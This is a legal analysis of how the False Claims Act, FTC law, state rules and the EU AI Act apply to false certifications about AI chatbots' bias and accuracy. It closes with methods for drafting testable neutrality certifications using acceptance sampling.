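The relator normally gets 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joins the suit and 25% to 30% if it does not. A judge can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, such as an engineer who designed a partisan system prompt and later reported it. Once one relator has filed, no other relator can sue over the same facts. If a relator continues without the government and loses, the supplier can recover its legal fees only if the suit was clearly frivolous, vexatious or meant to harass.

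A relator can also start a successful case and receive nothing. Gibson Dunn describes a 2026 Fifth Circuit decision about a veteran who accused a contractor of several frauds. The government joined the case but settled claims different from the veteran's, for more than $13 million. The veteran got no share, and the court held that a relator without a share cannot recover legal fees either. The same could happen to an engineer who reports a slanted chatbot if the government settles only over a false statement about where the supplier trained it.

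### Protection from retaliation

An employer may not punish an employee for lawful steps to pursue a False Claims Act suit or to stop a violation. An employee who wins a retaliation claim can get the job back, twice the lost pay, and legal fees. The employee must show that the law protected the activity, that the employer knew of it, and that it caused the punishment.

Brook Jackson's case shows how a retaliation claim can fail. Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She repeatedly told her supervisors about departures from the clinical trial's rules, and Ventavia fired her the same day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. The district judge dismissed her claim because she had not sufficiently alleged that she had engaged in protected activity or that Ventavia knew of it, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal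 in November 2026.

An AI engineer would therefore be safer linking a complaint to government money. "The chatbot is slanted" could be an ordinary quality report, but "We certified a slant rate below 2%, measured 12%, and are still billing the agency" is clearly a warning about a false claim.

### Pleading fraud in detail

Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a plaintiff to describe the circumstances of an alleged fraud "with particularity". Judges often summarise this as the who, what, when, where and how. The plaintiff must usually supply these details before getting access to the supplier's files.

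Suppose an outsider puts 3,000 political questions to the agency's public chatbot and finds 360 slanted answers, a rate of 12%. This is good evidence of how the chatbot behaves, but the supplier's certificate may be in a bid file that the outsider has never seen. The supplier might have promised neutrality, a rate below 2%, or only reasonable efforts. Without knowing the certificate's wording, the outsider can't say which statement was false.

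The outsider must also allege that the supplier asked for payment. The Eleventh Circuit has generally required details of an actual false claim, while the Fifth has accepted a detailed account of the scheme with reliable signs that the defendant sent bills. The Fifth Circuit's standard would be fairly easy to meet if the supplier's chatbot had been running for a year under a paid contract.

Rule 9(b) lets a plaintiff allege knowledge in general terms, but the complaint still needs facts that make that knowledge plausible. In *Sheldon*, the drug-price case, the manufacturer had asked Medicaid's regulator to reword a rule, and the regulator had declined. According to Gibson Dunn, the Fourth Circuit held that this helped support an inference of knowledge. An outsider might find similar evidence in public comments on GSA's draft clauses. A supplier's comment that nobody could guarantee a neutral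 model would be useful if the supplier later signed an unqualified guarantee.

### Suits based on public information

Under the public-disclosure bar, a judge must dismiss a qui tam suit if substantially the same allegations are already public through the news media, a federal report, audit or investigation, or a federal hearing in which the government took part. The bar doesn't apply if the government opposes dismissal or the relator is an "original source". An original source is someone who told the government before the information became public, or who has independent knowledge that materially adds to it and told the government before suing.

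Testing a public chatbot does not by itself trigger the bar, because a chatbot's answer to a tester is not a news report or a federal audit. The bar might apply if a newspaper has already published a similar test, but even then the article may disclose only part of the fraud. The D.C. Circuit reasoned in 1994 that an allegation of fraud is public when both the false and the true versions of the facts are public. An article reporting a 12% slant rate supplies the true version, but readers may not know that the supplier certified 2%.

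The outsider could ask the agency for the certificate under the Freedom of Information Act. But the Supreme Court held in *Schindler Elevator v. Kirk* (2011) that an agency's written reply to such a request is a federal "report", so a suit that relies on that reply and the newspaper's test could be barred. An outsider who has run a new test is in a better position, particularly if they sent the results to the government before publishing them.

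According to Gibson Dunn, the Justice Department attributes more than 45% of qui tam complaints since fiscal year 2024 to data miners, relators who search public government data for signs of fraud. In April 2026 the department invited data miners to explain their methods, how they check their findings, and why their signals indicate fraud. A tester with a random sample and a published grading method could answer those questions much better than someone with 50 hand-picked transcripts.

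An employee who has seen the supplier's internal tests usually has a much stronger case than this outsider.

| What the relator needs | Outsider who tested the chatbot | Employee who saw internal tests |
|---|---|---|
| The false statement | May not know what the supplier certified | May have seen the certificate or helped to write it |
| The true slant rate | Own test of the current public version | The supplier's results, with dates and versions |
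| Proof of knowledge | Mostly inference | Emails and the names of people who read the results |
| Requests for payment | Inference from the contract | Possibly first-hand knowledge |
| A way past the public-disclosure bar | Own new results, or the government's support | Usually independent inside knowledge |

The employee may still know only part of what happened. An engineer who ran the tests might never have seen an invoice, and a salesperson who prepared the bid might know nothing about the tests, but the two can sue together.

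### Suits filed and money recovered

Relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year ending September 2025. *Traditional FCA Enforcement Surges Amid Shifting Priorities* (Folly, Sarratt and Monaghan, 2026) calls this a record. *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports 980 suits in fiscal 2024 and 712 in fiscal 2023. Relators filed more than 780 in the first half of fiscal 2026.

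Settlements and judgments came to more than $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, up from $2.9 billion the year before. About $5.3 billion of the 2025 total came from cases that relators had started. The department published those figures on January 16, 2026, so it will probably publish the fiscal 2026 totals in January 2027.

The figures show that relators matter greatly to enforcement. But health care accounted for about 84% of the money in 2025, so we cannot tell from these figures how well relators would do against AI suppliers.

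### Are qui tam suits constitutional?

Some defendants argue that the Constitution does not allow private people to bring these suits. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they had used false diagnosis codes to overcharge Medicare. The government declined to join. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case, holding that a relator like Zafirov exercises so much federal power that she is an officer of the United States. Zafirov had not been appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for such officers.

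The Eleventh Circuit disagreed on September 1, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. Branch (2026) applied a test that requires an officer to exercise significant authority and hold a continuing position. A relator's role lasts for one case, and no other relator can take over the case. The relator gets a single payment, and only after a win. Branch compared relators to a surgeon who examined applicants for government pensions when asked and was paid for each examination. The Supreme Court had held in the 19th century that this surgeon was not an officer.

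The defendants pointed out that the Supreme Court had treated independent counsels, who once investigated senior officials, as officers even though each had only one task. Branch replied that an independent counsel was paid from public funds and that a successor could continue the work. Because relators hold no continuing position, the court did not decide whether their authority is significant.

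The court sent two other questions back to the trial judge. The Take Care Clause makes the President responsible for ensuring that the laws are faithfully executed, and the defendants argue that the President has too little control over relators. The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the President, and they argue that suing on the government's behalf is part of that power.

Every appeals court that has ruled so far on whether qui tam suits are constitutional has upheld them, according to Morrison Foerster. But three Supreme Court justices, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett, have expressed doubts about them, as have two Fifth Circuit judges. The firm expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* suggests that the justices are less likely to take *Zafirov* itself, because the appeals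 courts agree and part of the case is unfinished.

The Third Circuit could change that. It is considering an appeal by Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, against a $1.64 billion award, the largest ever to follow a False Claims Act jury verdict. Janssen argues that qui tam suits are unconstitutional and that the penalties are large enough to violate the Excessive Fines and Due Process Clauses. The court heard the case on March 18, 2026, and then appointed a special mediator. The appeal was still pending in October. If the parties settle, the court may never answer the constitutional question.

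If relators lost the right to sue, the government could still sue AI suppliers itself, and employees could still report false certificates to the government. But nobody could continue a case the government declined.

### The Justice Department's power to dismiss

The department can end a qui tam suit even if the relator objects. Branch notes that under the Supreme Court's *Polansky* decision (2023), judges must grant the department's request to dismiss in "all but the most exceptional cases". This power helps answer the Take Care objection, because a President whose lawyers can stop a suit has considerable control over it.

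The department has begun to use the power more often. Bureaucracy Times cites a letter in which Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote the 1986 amendments that strengthened the Act, counted about 25 dismissals in 2025. The average was about six a year under the previous administration. On September 18, 2026, the department revised the Justice Manual, its internal rulebook, to require its lawyers to consider dismissal whenever they decline to join a case and to keep reconsidering it as the case proceeds.

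Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the revision before leaving for a law firm, expects the department to use the power "more aggressively". He told Bloomberg News that defendants now have an opportunity to ask the government for a dismissal (Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026)). Lawyers disagree about how much will change in practice (Law360's *FCA Bar Debates Impact Of Updated Justice Manual*). Even 25 dismissals a year is few compared with 1,297 new suits.

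According to the National Law Review, the department seeks dismissal of suits that are meritless or inconsistent with current law, or that the supposedly defrauded agency does not support. Grassley objects that an agency may oppose a suit because it is embarrassed that it missed the fraud. In an AI case, an agency that had publicly praised its new chatbot might well oppose a suit to keep 360 slanted answers from being presented in court.

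In Jackson's vaccine case, the department declined to join the suit but later stepped in to have it dismissed. It argued that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy, and would burden several agencies with requests for evidence. The Fifth Circuit upheld that dismissal too. In a dispute about neutrality, the administration could use this power to decide which suits survive based on its own view of what is partisan.

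The September revision also restored a rule that informal guidance cannot create legal duties by itself. A supplier might cite that rule in defending a suit based only on the White House memorandum M-26-04, but it would not help a supplier that had breached its contract.

### Damages on a $10 million contract

Suppose an agency pays $10 million for a year of a chatbot service, billed in 12 equal invoices, all knowingly false. The supplier owes triple damages plus a penalty for each invoice. The Congressional Research Service put the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 per invoice in March 2026.

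| | The service was worthless | The service was worth 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss | $10,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Loss tripled | $30,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Penalties for 12 invoices | $171,696 to $343,428 | $171,696 to $343,428 |
| Total | $30,171,696 to $30,343,428 | $3,171,696 to $3,343,428 |

The penalties hardly affect either total here, but they matter more in small contracts. For the chatbot that costs $40,000 a month, a 10% loss over a year is $48,000. Triple that is $144,000, which is less than the minimum penalty for 12 invoices. Penalties can also make up most of the total when a company sends thousands of small bills, as they do in the award against Janssen.

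The totals would be lower if only some invoices were knowingly false. If the supplier learned of the fault before sending the sixth invoice, the last seven would total about $5.8 million, and tripling that loss for a worthless service would give $17.5 million. A judge may also double the loss instead of tripling it if the supplier reports the violation within 30 days of learning of it, cooperates fully, and does not yet know of any investigation.

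A developer that misleads a reseller may not owe a penalty for every invoice the reseller sends the government. In *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), a subcontractor sent three shipments of falsely marked radio tubes to a contractor, which then billed the government many times. The Supreme Court allowed three penalties against the subcontractor, one for each shipment. By that reasoning, a developer that gave a reseller one false attestation might owe only one penalty, although it could still owe triple damages.

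### How much was the service worth?

Courts normally compare what the government received with what the supplier promised. In *Bornstein*, the loss was the difference between the tubes' market value and what it would have been if they had met the specification.

The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning in the Science Applications case, where it also rejected the collective knowledge theory. The company had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission while allegedly hiding conflicts of interest. The trial judge told jurors to ignore any value in the company's work when calculating damages, and the appeals court held that this was an error. The government had to show that the advice was worth less than what it had paid for, though it could try to prove that the advice was worth nothing.

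The two measures can give very different results. In a 2016 case about Army buildings, a contractor falsely certified that all workers had received the required wages, but a subcontractor had underpaid its electricians by $9,916. The government wanted to triple the full cost of the electrical work, about $259,000, arguing that it would not have paid for work that broke the wage rules. The Sixth Circuit tripled only the $9,916, because the Army had received the buildings it ordered and was using the electrical work.

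Courts are more willing to treat the full price as damages when the government gets nothing of measurable value in return. In 2012 the Second Circuit upheld damages based on the full grant payments for a Cornell fellowship programme that had not provided the AIDS-related research training it promised. The government had paid for a particular kind of training and received no product it could keep.

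A slanted chatbot seems more like the Army buildings, because the agency has a working service. A plaintiff could reply that Executive Order 14319 tells agencies to buy only models that follow its principles, so the agency would have paid nothing if it had known the truth. That argument helps to prove materiality, but under the D.C. and Sixth Circuits' approach it does not prove that the service was worthless.

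The right reduction is hard to calculate for a model that works most of the time. Suppose the chatbot answers routine questions well, but 12% of all its answers are slanted instead of the promised 2%. If it gives 100,000 answers a month, that is 10,000 extra slanted answers. At ten minutes per correction, the agency needs about ten more employees, who cost $1 million a year at $100,000 each. That would support the 10% figure. But if nobody can tell which answers need correcting, staff must read all 100,000, and the chatbot may save the agency very little.

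The lost value also depends on why the agency bought the chatbot. If it wanted help with forms and opening hours, the slanted answers may have reduced the chatbot's value only slightly. If it bought the chatbot specifically to explain disputed policies before an election, and had to withdraw it, a jury could reasonably find that it was worth almost nothing. Bids from rival suppliers might show how much less the agency would have paid for a model with a 12% slant rate. Each percentage point of lost value adds $300,000 to the tripled damages.

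Damages for false statements about training are even harder to calculate. If the developer secretly trained the chatbot on the agency's emails, the chatbot may still work as well as promised and may be worth no less on the market. The plaintiff could argue that confidentiality was part of what the agency paid for. A court can impose penalties even if it finds no financial loss.

How damages are measured also affects whether anyone brings the case. A relator who pursued the case without the government and won the full amount would receive about $7.5 million to $9.1 million if the service was worthless, but about $0.8 million to $1 million if it was worth 10% less. A lawyer working for a share of the recovery might accept the first case and refuse the second, because both could take years of argument over the same test results.

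## Which other laws punish false claims about AI behaviour?

The False Claims Act applies to a false claim about a chatbot only if federal money is involved. But other authorities can act if a supplier makes the same claim on its website, to a hospital, to investors or in a published safety report. US regulators have challenged a stated error rate, a claim of zero bias and a claimed accuracy of 98%. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court has decided how much evidence the companies needed to support their claims.

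### Pieces Technologies and a rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it their patients' data in real time. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the company and announced in September 2024 that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals.

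By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident of its claim. If a clinician needs five minutes to check a summary against the patient's record, the checking would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Refuting the claim would take much less work. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 summaries would contain two or more severe hallucinations only about 0.5% of the time, so finding two would be strong evidence against the claim.

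Both calculations depend on what "severe" means. The settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose in its advertising what its metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, to have an outside auditor substantiate them. A hospital that knows the definition can at least check a sample of its own summaries against it.

Texas consumer law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The healthcare AI firm, Pieces, paid nothing but signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance" that lasts five years. The company told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind the assurance on request after one year. It also denied wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

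### The FTC's rule on prior evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, the general US ban on deceptive business practices. It expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it, a requirement the FTC calls substantiation. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors including the type of product, the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing. An advertiser that claims to have a particular kind of proof, for example by writing "tests show", must have that proof.

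The FTC can therefore challenge a claim because it is false or because the company had too little evidence for it. Suppose the chatbot's supplier advertises a slant rate below 2% without testing, and an outside test later finds a rate of 1%. The claim was true, so a False Claims Act case would fail, but the FTC could still object that the supplier had no basis for it. Suppose instead that the supplier tested carefully and measured a rate below 2%, but the real rate is 12%. Its honest belief would defeat a False Claims Act case but not necessarily an FTC case, because the FTC does not have to prove that a company knew its claim was false.

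If a company contests the case, the FTC still has the burden of proof. The company has to say what evidence it relied on, and the FTC must then show that this evidence was inadequate. Showing this is usually easier than proving what a manager believed when signing a certificate.

The FTC's sanctions are also weaker. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended its main way of getting refunds in court. Most cases end with an order about future conduct. In December 2024, the maximum penalty for breaking such an order was $51,744 per violation.

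### IntelliVision and "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sells facial recognition software, which its parent company has built into home security systems. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision's website promised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The company also told business customers that its software was among the most accurate on the market, and advertised that nobody could fool the system with a photo.

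IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests facial recognition for the US government. In the published results, the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. In December 2023 none of its algorithms ranked among the 100 best at recognising two images of the same person. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people and then used technology to generate variants of those images.

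The FTC alleged that the claims about market-leading accuracy and millions of faces were false or misleading. It alleged that the claims about bias were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it did not have to choose among those grounds. A claim of zero bias is about as hard to support as a claim that a chatbot never takes a side, because a large enough test will find some difference between almost any two groups.

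Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, supported the case against IntelliVision but declined to define bias. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he wrote that unequal error rates are not necessarily the best definition, and that others might consider the developers' intentions, their diligence in training, or whether the differences reflect reality. But because IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, he thought the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation by consumers. One was that the software had equal error rates across race and sex, which it did not.

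In a False Claims Act case, an AI supplier that called its model "neutral" can argue that the word is too vague to be false, or that it honestly had one meaning in mind. Ferguson's approach would be worse for the supplier, which would need evidence for every reasonable meaning or would have to state which one it meant. His statement is one official's opinion and does not bind courts, though it relies on FTC policy from 1984.

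The FTC made the order final by a 5–0 vote in January 2025. The order prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting how its software performs, including for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company may claim accuracy or lack of bias only if it has competent and reliable testing to support the claim.

### Workado and the 98% detector

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, students and other writers, and advertised an accuracy of 98.3%. The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado traces the figure to an undergraduate thesis in Norway. The students who wrote it had built a model to detect machine-written academic text, trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and put it online for free. Workado used the model unmodified and took its accuracy figure from the students' tests on academic text.

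The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado advertised the tool for marketing copy and for text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, but had never tested it on either. If it had tested it on 100 marketing texts, it would have seen about 25 errors instead of the two that its claim implied.

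The FTC wrote that the tool would do "barely better than a coin toss" for someone checking whether their AI-written copy would be detected. That is fair for a user who submits only AI-written text, but it understates how well the detector distinguishes AI text from human text. If the two published figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human ones. At those rates, out of 100 texts of each kind, it would flag 53 AI texts and 4 human ones, whereas a coin toss would flag about 50 of each. The detector was useful, though far less accurate than Workado claimed.

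Workado was in much the same position as a company that resells another developer's LLM. But unlike Govplace, the computer reseller that could rely on its supplier's certification, Workado had no assurance from the students about marketing text, and their figures contradicted its claim. An AI reseller would make a similar mistake if it quoted a developer's bias score for English questions when selling a chatbot for use in Spanish.

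The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), as proposed that April, allows Workado to make claims about a detector's effectiveness only if it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes the claim. The company must keep the test data, the reasons why those data suit the expected uses, records of any steps to avoid overlap between training and test data, and any results that contradict its claims. The order lasts 20 years, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

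The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The proposed order mentions such a provision by name but does not contain one, and the FTC's summary of the final order, approved in August 2025, does not list the duty either. Workado must therefore keep its evidence for the FTC, but apparently need not show it to customers.

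### Changes in FTC policy since 2025

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. The FTC had objected that customers could use the tool to write fake reviews, but it later found that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It does not appear to have reopened the IntelliVision or Workado orders, which have a stronger legal basis because they concern the companies' own claims.

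The FTC has also continued to bring cases about false AI claims. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other marketing firms to pay a total of $930,000 (FTC, 2026). They had sold small businesses an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to pick up conversations through smart devices and target advertisements. According to the National Law Review, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data at all, so the case needed no statistical test of the AI's performance.

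A proposal from July 2026 comes closer to the federal rules on neutrality. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would treat some undisclosed steering of a model's answers as deception. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have led consumers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that deliberately designs its system to pursue a hidden ideological aim may deceive them. Errors caused by the technology's limits generally do not raise the same concern.

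Under this theory, a supplier that secretly told its chatbot to favour one party could be liable even if it never certified neutrality. A disclosure could protect the supplier only if it were prominent enough to change what users expect. The FTC would still have to prove that the slant was deliberate, using the same kinds of evidence as in any dispute about a developer's intent. The theory also depends on consumers expecting objectivity from every chatbot, which a court might doubt.

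The proposal partly targets state laws. The FTC (2026) argues that Colorado's AI law appears to push companies to alter outputs to serve the state's ideological goals, and that federal law may override such rules. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

### Invented AI capabilities and investors

Securities law protects people who invest in an AI company or through one, rather than people who buy its product. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Delphia had said it used AI to analyse its clients' data and choose investments, but it had no such capability.

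In a larger case, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, in April 2025. Saniger had raised more than $42 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete online purchases. Prosecutors alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand.

The main rule against securities fraud requires intent or recklessness, but the SEC can use other provisions, including one on investment advisers, against a company that was only negligent. If the chatbot's supplier measured 12% and then repeated its 2% claim to investors, it could face a securities case as well as one under the False Claims Act.

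### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers what developers of the most powerful AI models say about catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Unlike AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information. The largest must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

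California's frontier model disclosure law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that large developers must also not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule would cover a false claim that a chatbot is politically neutral.

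DLA Piper (2025) quotes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions. Suppose a developer asks its model 200 questions about biological weapons, gets no dangerous answers, and announces that the model cannot help anyone build one. The developer may sincerely believe this, but a model that gives dangerous answers to 1.5% of such questions could pass the same test, so the statement may not be reasonable. Under the False Claims Act, by contrast, a sincere belief can be a defence even if it is unreasonable.

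Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to sign a declaration of conformity before selling the system in the EU. This declaration, which is similar to a supplier's certificate, states that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the provider must keep it for ten years. The instructions for use must also include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Many providers assess their own systems without an outside examiner.

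A chatbot that only answers tax questions would probably not count as high-risk, but one that helps officials decide who qualifies for public benefits probably would.

Under the Act, a provider that fails in its main duties, including the declaration, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority that has requested it can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, but this fine does not cover a false statement made only to a customer. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the two maximums are €60 million and €20 million. Smaller companies face the lower of each pair of limits.

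The EU AI Act's rules on fines took effect on August 2, 2025, but the duties for most high-risk systems were due to start a year later. The European Commission proposed postponing those duties, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to start them in December 2027 for most uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers of general-purpose models, such as most LLMs, have had separate duties since August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, including for intentionally or negligently giving it misleading information.

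### How the laws compare

| Law | What the authority or plaintiff must prove | Mental state | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | A material falsehood connected to a claim for federal money | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard | Triple the loss, plus a penalty per claim |
| FTC Act | A material claim that was false, misleading or unsupported | None | An order, then penalties for breaking it |
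| Texas consumer law | A false or misleading statement in trade | Usually none | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Securities law | A material falsehood or half-truth told to investors | Negligence, recklessness or intent, depending on the provision | Fines and repayment; prison in criminal cases |
| SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a safety framework | None stated, but reasonable statements in good faith are exempt | Up to $1 million per violation |
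| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A breach of the provider's duties, or misleading information given to an authority | None stated, but intent or negligence affects the fine | Up to 3% of turnover for breach of duty, 1% for misleading information |

The two main US laws would treat the supplier that never tested its chatbot differently. If it advertised a slant rate below 2%, the FTC would need to prove little more than the lack of tests. A whistleblower suing over the same claim in a bid would have to prove that the real rate was higher, that the agency cared, and that someone at the company was at least aware of the risk that the claim was false. But the whistleblower could win millions of dollars, while the FTC might obtain only a promise to test in future.

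An FTC case could also make a whistleblower's suit harder. If the FTC published a complaint about the chatbot, the public-disclosure bar, which covers federal investigations, might block an outsider who later sued over the same facts. An engineer who had seen the supplier's internal results could probably still sue. The engineer could not prove the case with a settlement in which the supplier neither admits nor denies the allegations, but might be able to prove it with test records that the FTC's order required the supplier to keep.

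## How can a certification be written so that it can be tested and enforced?

The agency and the supplier can agree on what would prove a certification false before anyone signs it. "The model is ideologically neutral" doesn't specify what that would be, but a drafter can fix the sentence by adding to it step by step.

### Rewriting the certification

| Addition | What it makes provable | What it leaves out |
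|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule: two of three reviewers find that the answer gives only one major party's case, unasked | Whether a particular answer is slanted | Factual errors and views outside the two parties |
| Test population: the public's English questions about disputed policies | Which answers count | Other languages and long conversations |
| Maximum rate: 2% | How many slanted answers are too many | Whether they all concern the same tax |
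| Model version, system prompt, filters and settings | Whether a critic tested the right system | Every other version |
| Confidence level: 95% | Whether the supplier had enough evidence | The remaining chance of a lucky result |
| Date | When the statement had to be true | Every later day |
| Duty to report changes | Whether the supplier hid a change it knew about | Changes that nobody noticed |

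With all seven additions, the certification might read:

> On March 1, 2027, the supplier tested version 4.1 of the assistant with the system prompt, filters and settings listed in Annex A. The agency drew 600 questions at random from the English questions about disputed policies that the public sent it in January 2027. Six or fewer answers were slanted. An answer is slanted if at least two of three reviewers chosen by the agency find that it presents only one major party's case when the user did not ask for that. The supplier therefore states, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of this version's answers to such questions are slanted. It has given the agency the results of every slant test it has run on this version. It will report any change to the items in Annex A within seven days of learning of it, and will not describe a changed version as certified until that version passes the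 same test.

"With 95% confidence" means that a chatbot with a slant rate of 2% or more would do this well in fewer than 5% of such tests.

The text keeps the test result, the claimed rate and the promise about changes in separate sentences because courts treat facts and promises differently.

The contract should also state what happens if the rate is too high. Suppose the monthly fee falls from $40,000 to $30,000 whenever the rate is 2% or more. That term is better evidence of materiality than simply calling the certification material, because it shows what the agency would have done had it known the truth. But the supplier can use the same term to limit damages. For seven knowingly false invoices, it would argue that the loss was $70,000, or $210,000 when tripled. If the service was worthless, the tripled loss would be $840,000.

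### Acceptance sampling

The limit of six slanted answers comes from acceptance sampling, in which a buyer agrees in advance how many defects in a sample will lead it to reject the batch. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed the method at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, and the US military used it to inspect munitions in the Second World War.

A sampling plan has to control both the risk that the agency accepts a chatbot that is too slanted and the risk that it rejects one that is good enough. Here the agency rejects the chatbot if at least seven of its 600 answers are slanted.

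| Real slant rate | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 61% | 39% |
| 2% | 4.4% | 96% |
| 3% | 0.09% | 99.9% |

The test therefore has a 4.4% chance of wrongly accepting a chatbot whose real rate is 2%, and a 3.3% chance of wrongly rejecting one whose real rate is 0.5%. A supplier whose chatbot has a real rate of 1% could truthfully certify a rate below 2%, but would fail the test 39% of the time. To be reasonably sure of passing, the supplier needs a chatbot with a real rate well below the limit.

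A shorter test would shift more of the risk to the supplier. If the agency asked 150 questions and allowed no slanted answers, it would accept a chatbot with a 2% rate of slanted answers only 4.8% of the time, but it would also reject one with a 0.5% rate more than half the time. The longer test is practical, since three reviewers who each need two minutes per answer would need 60 hours in total.

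The plan must also limit repeat attempts. A chatbot with a rate of 2% has a 13% chance of passing at least once in three tries, so a supplier that fails should have to change the system before trying again.

Unlike a batch of shells, a chatbot can change after inspection, so the agency needs a new test for each version and may not have long to run it. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic scheduled for retirement on November 30, 2026, with 61 days' notice. A supplier that had certified that version for a year would have needed a new certification partway through. The final GSA clause sets a target of 15 or 30 days of access to a successor model, which is enough time for 60 hours of reading if the agency has already chosen its reviewers.

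### Secret questions and public rules

According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA's June draft would have let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it cited bias as the basis for an adverse action.

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train a model to pass it. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which opposed the draft terms, acknowledged the concern that models could be trained this way. Research on mathematics tests suggests that the concern is justified for some models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' accuracy on a popular public benchmark with their accuracy on new, similar questions. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions, although the leading models showed little sign of having been trained to answer the old ones.

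But a supplier that doesn't know the standard can work hard to meet a reasonable reading of it and still fail. The association added that different agencies might interpret the principles differently, and that an agency's methods might change with its leadership or after a contract dispute. It expected suppliers to raise their prices to cover the risk. This would hurt small companies most, since they often lack the lawyers to interpret vague requirements.

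Both sides could get most of what they want if the agency published the rules and kept the questions secret, as in a school exam. The supplier would know the scoring rule, the population, the pass mark and some practice questions. This is close to what the association asked GSA for. If the chatbot slants 1% of its answers to the practice questions and 8% of its answers to the secret ones, the supplier has probably trained it on the practice set.

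The supplier also needs protection against an agency that picks harsher questions after a quarrel. The agency can give the supplier a hash of the question list before the test, then reveal the list afterwards. If the revealed list produces the same hash, nobody changed the questions. A matching hash doesn't prove that the original selection was fair, so an outsider should draw the questions at random.

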